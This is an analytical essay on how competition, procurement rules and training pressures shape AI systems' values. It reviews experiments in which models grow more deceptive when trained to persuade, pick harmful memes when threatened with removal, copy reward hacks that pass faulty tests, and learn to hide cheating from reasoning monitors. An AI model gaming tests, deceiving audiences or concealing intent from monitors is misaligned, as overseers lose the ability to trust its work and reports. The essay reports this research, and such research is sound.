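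On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

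Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. A loss that large gives other developers a strong reason to accept "any lawful use", whatever they think of surveillance. The designation was not mainly about efficiency, though the majority did raise the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down during an operation. An ordinary company that found a model too restrictive would cancel its subscription without outsiders hearing about it.

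### Political neutrality as a condition of sale

Other federal agencies select for political neutrality. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The White House's Office of Management and Budget turned it into purchasing rules that December. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires every new federal contract for a language model to address two principles. Models must be truthful about facts and open about uncertainty, and they must not favor "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

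Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their procedures. Vendors must supply their usage policies and model documentation, and an agency can also ask for the developer's instructions to the model or the results of bias tests. If a vendor refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract. The rules exempt national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply them there too. They expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

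Someone still has to decide what counts as neutral. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, proposed a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as its example of a dogma. If an official asks a model why a company employs few women engineers, readers would disagree about whether an answer that mentions discrimination is fact or ideology. The draft let the government test models on its own benchmarks without disclosing them. A vendor that can't see the test has a reason to make its model avoid such subjects, even though the first principle calls for truthful answers.

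The draft also shows how one buyer's condition can spread to other buyers. It gave the government a license for "any lawful Government purpose". Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) notes that this was one of the terms Anthropic had resisted. GSA had already removed Anthropic from its contract programs. The draft also barred AI systems from refusing requests because of their vendors' discretionary policies. GSA specified that vendors would not have to retrain their models to comply, so it was selecting among settings and instructions. A developer could have met the condition with a special government version.

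Vendors pushed back, and GSA dropped both terms in June. The license now covers only the work defined in the contract, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. The neutrality terms stayed in the revised draft. The privacy group EPIC and three other organizations called them ill-defined and asked GSA to remove them (EPIC, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to parts of the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued the clause in early October with some of the changes industry groups requested, and it took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

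Even the federal government had to bargain with its suppliers. A county benefits office lacks that bargaining power and must choose among the models on sale. If developers find it cheaper to change one model for everyone than to maintain a separate federal version, the county will get the federal government's idea of neutrality without asking for it.

### One model in many organizations

When many buyers adopt the same system, they all make the same mistakes. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to five employers, and each wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 1 in 100,000. If all five switch to the same model, which wrongly rejects only 5%, each employer halves its wrongful rejections, but one in 20 qualified applicants is now rejected by all five.

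Recruiters share prejudices and read the same advice, so employers' mistakes were always partly correlated. Still, a woman rejected by one recruiter for a gap in her work history could hope that the next would ask about it. If every employer uses the same model, applying elsewhere doesn't help her.

The employers can lose as well. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modeled two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The firm that hires second takes the best remaining candidate on its list. If both firms use the algorithm, the second has no independent ranking to help it find good candidates the algorithm underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in some cases each firm does best to use the algorithm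 whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if they both used their own recruiters.

Hendrycks expects competition to preserve variety among AI systems because a mixed population withstands shocks better, much as a farmer who plants several kinds of seed is less likely to lose the whole crop to one disease. The farmer owns the whole field and so gets the benefit of that variety, but an employer that pays more for an unusual model bears the full cost while most of the benefit goes to applicants and other employers. In terms of the delegation inequality, hardly any of the harm from shared errors falls on the organization that chose the common model.

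### What pushes the other way

Liability can reverse the choice between the two systems in the earlier example. The system that sends doubtful appeals to caseworkers costs $24,000 more and prevents $100,000 of harm, so an office that bears more than 24% of the harm should prefer it. If courts or appeals raised the office's share from 20% to 30%, the office would have a financial reason to choose the more careful system.

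Regulation works differently because it can bind every rival at once. If a state requires every health insurer to have a clinician review each refusal, none of them loses business to a competitor that skips the review, and the growth advantage in the share formula disappears. Insurers can still compete by reviewing faster, and those in states without the rule keep their advantage.

Reputation seems weaker, because it works only if customers can see what a system does and care enough to leave. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) studied public documents and reports about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and concluded that ethics teams can keep their formal place in a company while losing influence over what it releases. Frimpong also notes that penalties, delays and lost trust may outweigh what a company gained by moving fast. But all four companies faced intense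 competition, so the study can't show how much competition contributed.

The largest difference from evolution is that developers set many values centrally. Ao and Wu list some limits that customers can't switch off. OpenAI has platform rules that neither businesses nor users can override, Anthropic has "hard constraints", and Google always blocks certain harms, though it lets businesses adjust its filters for others. xAI puts more emphasis on user control. Nothing can change every member of an animal species at once, but a developer that dislikes a trait may be able to remove it with one update, even if the trait has spread to 73% of its customers over five years.

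Developers also face competition, and Hendrycks argues that even if some build well-behaved systems, others will build less ethical ones that outcompete them. How much this matters depends on the number of serious rivals. If one developer dominated, the values in use would mostly be the ones it chose, as in Hendrycks's own optimistic scenario, but nearly every office would use the same model and repeat its mistakes. More developers would give the rejected applicant a second chance, but would also make it easier for buyers to find a system that never sends a doubtful case to a caseworker.

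## Experiments on models under competitive pressure

An AI system that handles appeals might stop referring doubtful ones to caseworkers because its developer trained it on results that favored closing cases, because the office told it to close more, or because it copied other agents whose files showed they had closed theirs. Training changes the model itself and can affect everything it does later. An instruction affects only the tasks that include it, and copying requires an example. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested all three causes, but none involved a real organization choosing between systems.

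### Training on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign speeches based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou always instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

For each source, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people each said which they preferred and why. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all 20 from short character descriptions (the samples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*).

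El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to produce the message most of the audience had preferred and discarded the other one. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments, which could help it learn what had worked in a message. They compared the trained models with the untrained ones on 1,024 new sources for each task and used a larger model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for harmful content.

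They summarize the results as 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split. "6.3% more sales" means that shoppers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time when the untrained model's pitch was the alternative. The increases in harmful content are relative changes:

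relative change = (rate after − rate before) ÷ rate before

A low starting rate can therefore make a small change look large. The last column below gives the gain for that row's model and training method.

| Content | Model and training | Before | After | Relative change | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales pitches | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% | 5.9 |
| Election disinformation | Qwen, rejection | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% | 2.4 |
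| Populist language | Qwen, rejection | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% | 2.4 |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% | 7.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen, text feedback | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% | 7.5 |

The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing means about 27 deceptive pitches in 1,024 instead of 23. The 188.6% increase in disinformation means about 49 posts containing it instead of 17. Even the smaller increase would matter to a company that sends a million pitches, since about 3,200 more would be deceptive.

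The sales and election summaries also combine results from different versions. The Llama version that gained 6.3 points in sales had only 5.7% more deceptive pitches. The 4.9-point gain in votes was Llama's, while the 22.3% increase in disinformation was Qwen's. (Llama's own election disinformation rose by 26.2%, so the correct pairing is slightly worse.)

Some results don't fit the overall pattern. Text feedback made Llama's social media posts more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's sales by only 0.08 points, yet the share of its pitches that were deceptive rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. That increase is only about five pitches, so some of it may be due to chance.

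The results also depend on the definitions used. GPT-4o counted a message as disinformation if it contained a number that was not in the source. This rule caught a post that put the deaths in a bombing at 80 when the article reported at least 78. It would also flag a correct figure from elsewhere and miss a lie without a number. El and Zou checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels by hand and mostly agreed with them, but GPT-4o had missed 4 of the 10 messages they thought encouraged unsafe acts. The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back", and deciding whether such phrases are harmful is a value judgment.

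The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won these people over at least as well on average. Deceptive pitches rose by 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%.

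In the only test with real people, 38 participants compared 49 pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time. This was close to the simulated result, so the models' persuasiveness carried over to people. But El and Zou didn't train a model on real people's choices, and real customers might have rejected descriptions with invented details.

### How training spreads traits that nobody rewards

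One of the trained models described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. Nobody had rewarded the model for inventing materials. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how such a trait can spread anyway if it tends to appear in the answers that win:

change in the trait = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Here *s* is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and *ω* is the number by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance, Cov, is positive when answers with the trait gain more probability than the others. Biologists use the same relation, part of the Price equation, to describe how traits spread under natural selection.

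Suppose half of a model's pitches contain an invented detail, and a training step makes those pitches 1.1 times as likely and the others 0.9 times as likely. The covariance between containing an invented detail and this multiplier is 0.05, so the share with invented details rises from 50% to 55%. This calculation applies the formula for how a configuration spreads among offices to a model's possible answers. Training can spread a trait this way only if the trait already appears in some of those answers.

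Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the model earned a reward only for a correct answer. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model followed nearly every wrong hint in a later test. With four options, a random guess is right only a quarter of the time, so a model that was bad at arithmetic could earn more by following the hints than by guessing.

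Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. This kind of training rewards a model for good results. Developers who knew which pressure led to an unwanted behavior could change that pressure instead of correcting the behavior afterward.

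These researchers worry about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward instead of doing the task for its own sake. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes this more likely. That seems plausible, because guessing what the grader will reward could help with both coding tests and medical questions, unlike a trick that only works on coding tests.

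The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in training sided more often with what they had been taught their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce this effect in Olmo 3, an open model. That result suggests that this kind of training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking, though a failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 finding.

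### Targets, threats and rules

An office can also change what a model does without training it. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models play investors who earn "karma", a score based on upvotes, by posting memes on Reddit. In each round, a model read about a real event that had gone viral, then chose a meme and a community to post it in. Some of the memes were harmless jokes, while the researchers classified others as harmful because, for example, they contained slurs or mocked people's disabilities.

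In the high-pressure version, the instructions set a higher karma target and warned that the simulation would remove the model if it missed the target. They also said the model had been losing for several rounds and was to blame. All ten models chose harmful memes more often in this version, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1's share of harmful choices rose from 39.1% to 60.9%, and Mistral Small's from 31.0% to 37.9%.

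These changes are far larger in absolute terms than El and Zou's, but the models already chose many harmful memes without the pressure. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose them 78.8% of the time. The "harmful" category was also broad. When the researchers sorted 380 of these choices by hand, they judged 152 genuinely harmful and 228 merely edgy.

Sakib and colleagues gave three of the models the same 33 events and varied the instructions separately to find out which part of the pressure mattered.

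| Change to the instructions | Change in harmful choices (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue karma aggressively | −2.0 | −12.2 to 8.2 |
| Add threatening language | −3.0 | −10.1 to 3.0 |
| Double the target | −1.0 | −10.2 to 8.2 |
| Remove models that miss the target | +9.2 | 1.0 to 17.3 |

Only the removal rule had a clear effect, even though the instructions stated it calmly. But in an earlier test by the same team, a higher target alone raised harmful choices by 9.3 points on average, so it is unclear whether a target without a threat leads models to break rules. When told to pursue karma aggressively, GPT-5.1 chose fewer harmful memes (15.2% instead of 27.3%), while Qwen3-32B chose more (59.4% instead of 51.5%).

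Other tests have put goals in conflict with rules. Sakib and colleagues cite MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of 134 text-based games in which agents pursuing rewards tended to seek power. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, explicit rules against lying were only partly effective.

The models in the meme market chose harmful memes even more often when they advised a client than when they invested for themselves, by 9.1 points on average. Their choices therefore may not show that they valued their own survival over other people's feelings. They may have predicted that shocking memes would earn more and worked harder for whoever needed the karma.

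That expectation was wrong. If *b* is a meme's base value, a harmless meme posted to the right community earned 6*b*. A harmful one had a 30% chance of removal, which cost 4*b*, so its expected value was

0.7 × 6*b* − 0.3 × 4*b* = 3*b*

Harmful memes had slightly higher base values, but not high enough to offset the risk of removal. When all ten models competed, the three that chose the fewest harmful memes took the top three places. Hendrycks expects competition to favor agents with fewer constraints. Here it favored the more restrained ones, but only because the researchers had set a large enough penalty. In a typical event, harmful memes would have become competitive if the chance of removal had been below about 9%.

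The removal penalty apparently didn't make the models behave better. They chose a harmful meme 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% of the time after a round without one. This comparison is limited evidence, because the models that chose the most harmful memes also had the most removals. In a better test, raising the stated chance of removal from 30% to 50% also didn't reduce harmful choices.

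The pressure also changed the explanations that a human reviewer would read. GPT-5.1 mentioned a risk or harm every time it chose a harmful meme without pressure, but only 43% of the time under pressure. The researchers searched for words such as "offensive" and "risky", so they measured only what the model wrote. A reviewer who relied on those warnings would see fewer of them as harmful choices became more common.

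### Agents that copy a cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that were teammates rather than rivals. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. They were instructed not to write code for particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

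Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. The cause was a sentence in their instructions, which didn't ask them to cheat but told them that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who didn't get it.

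In the later rounds, agents imitated their teammates. Among those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents seem to have treated acceptance partly as permission, since the share who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

An agent that cheats shows other agents a method that works. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. If a benefits office's agents can read one another's case files, marking a bad decision as wrong but leaving it in the files may not stop other agents from copying it.

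Warnings from an honest teammate could reduce cheating. When one agent in a team cheated, 61 of 80 others followed. After one warning in the team's chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the record did not label the cheat.

Imitation didn't last the way training does. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbors' work. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

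A copied cheat could become permanent if a developer used the accepted work to train the next model, but Vaid didn't test this. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. Cheating is harder to define in a hardship appeal, where there is no test with an expected answer.

### Training unwanted behavior down

In Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that in another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This suggests that Anthropic reduced the behavior between generations. But the two studies used different tests, so they can't show how much of the difference came from training.

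The equation for how traits spread also implies that a trait becomes rarer when it is more common in losing answers. A developer can therefore suppress an unwanted trait by penalizing it, if someone has thought to measure it. El and Zou suggest checking for harmful content during training but warn that no set of checks will cover every kind of bad behavior.

A developer can also teach a model to hide its cheating. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to detect cheating in models' written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained hard against it, the models kept cheating but stopped writing that they intended to. The result for Claude Opus 5.5 is more reassuring because Vaid examined the submitted code, which would have passed the faulty test if the model had cheated.

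Developers of closed models can also refuse some kinds of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, it accepted the sales and social media jobs but rejected the one on election messages as unsafe. Anyone with suitable hardware can train an open model such as Llama on election messages, as El and Zou did.

### What the results mean for a seller

Suppose a shop and its rival compete for 1,000 customers and both use the untrained Llama, so each makes 500 sales. If the shop trains its model with text feedback and gets El and Zou's result, it makes 559 sales, which adds $590 in profit at $10 per sale. It also sends about three more deceptive pitches, so the training is profitable unless each extra one costs the shop more than about $185, which is much more than a refund would cost.

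If the rival trains its model in the same way, the sales split evenly again, but both shops now send more deceptive pitches. Either shop would lose 59 sales if it alone went back to its earlier model. El and Zou call this a race to the bottom.

But the shops may not need the deception. Even if all 26 deceptive pitches in 1,000 won sales that honest pitches would have lost, they would explain fewer than half of the 59 extra sales. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag. A shop could pay 3 cents to check each pitch, or $30 for all 1,000, and probably keep most of the $590 from the extra sales. Its decision to check would depend on whether deceptive pitches ever cost it money.

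El and Zou's simulated shoppers never received the case, so they couldn't discover that it wasn't silicone. Real customers return products, write bad reviews and sometimes sue, which might make a dishonest model less profitable over time. None of the experiments included such feedback or let people refuse to deal with a system they distrusted, as they can in Ao and Wu's model.

These studies also didn't include a buyer that compared two systems, paid for one and decided a year later whether to renew. When a real office threatens to cancel its contract, it puts pressure on the vendor, and the threat reaches the model only if someone types it into the instructions. The vendor might respond by retraining the model, improving its software or cutting the price, and only some of those responses would change the model's values.
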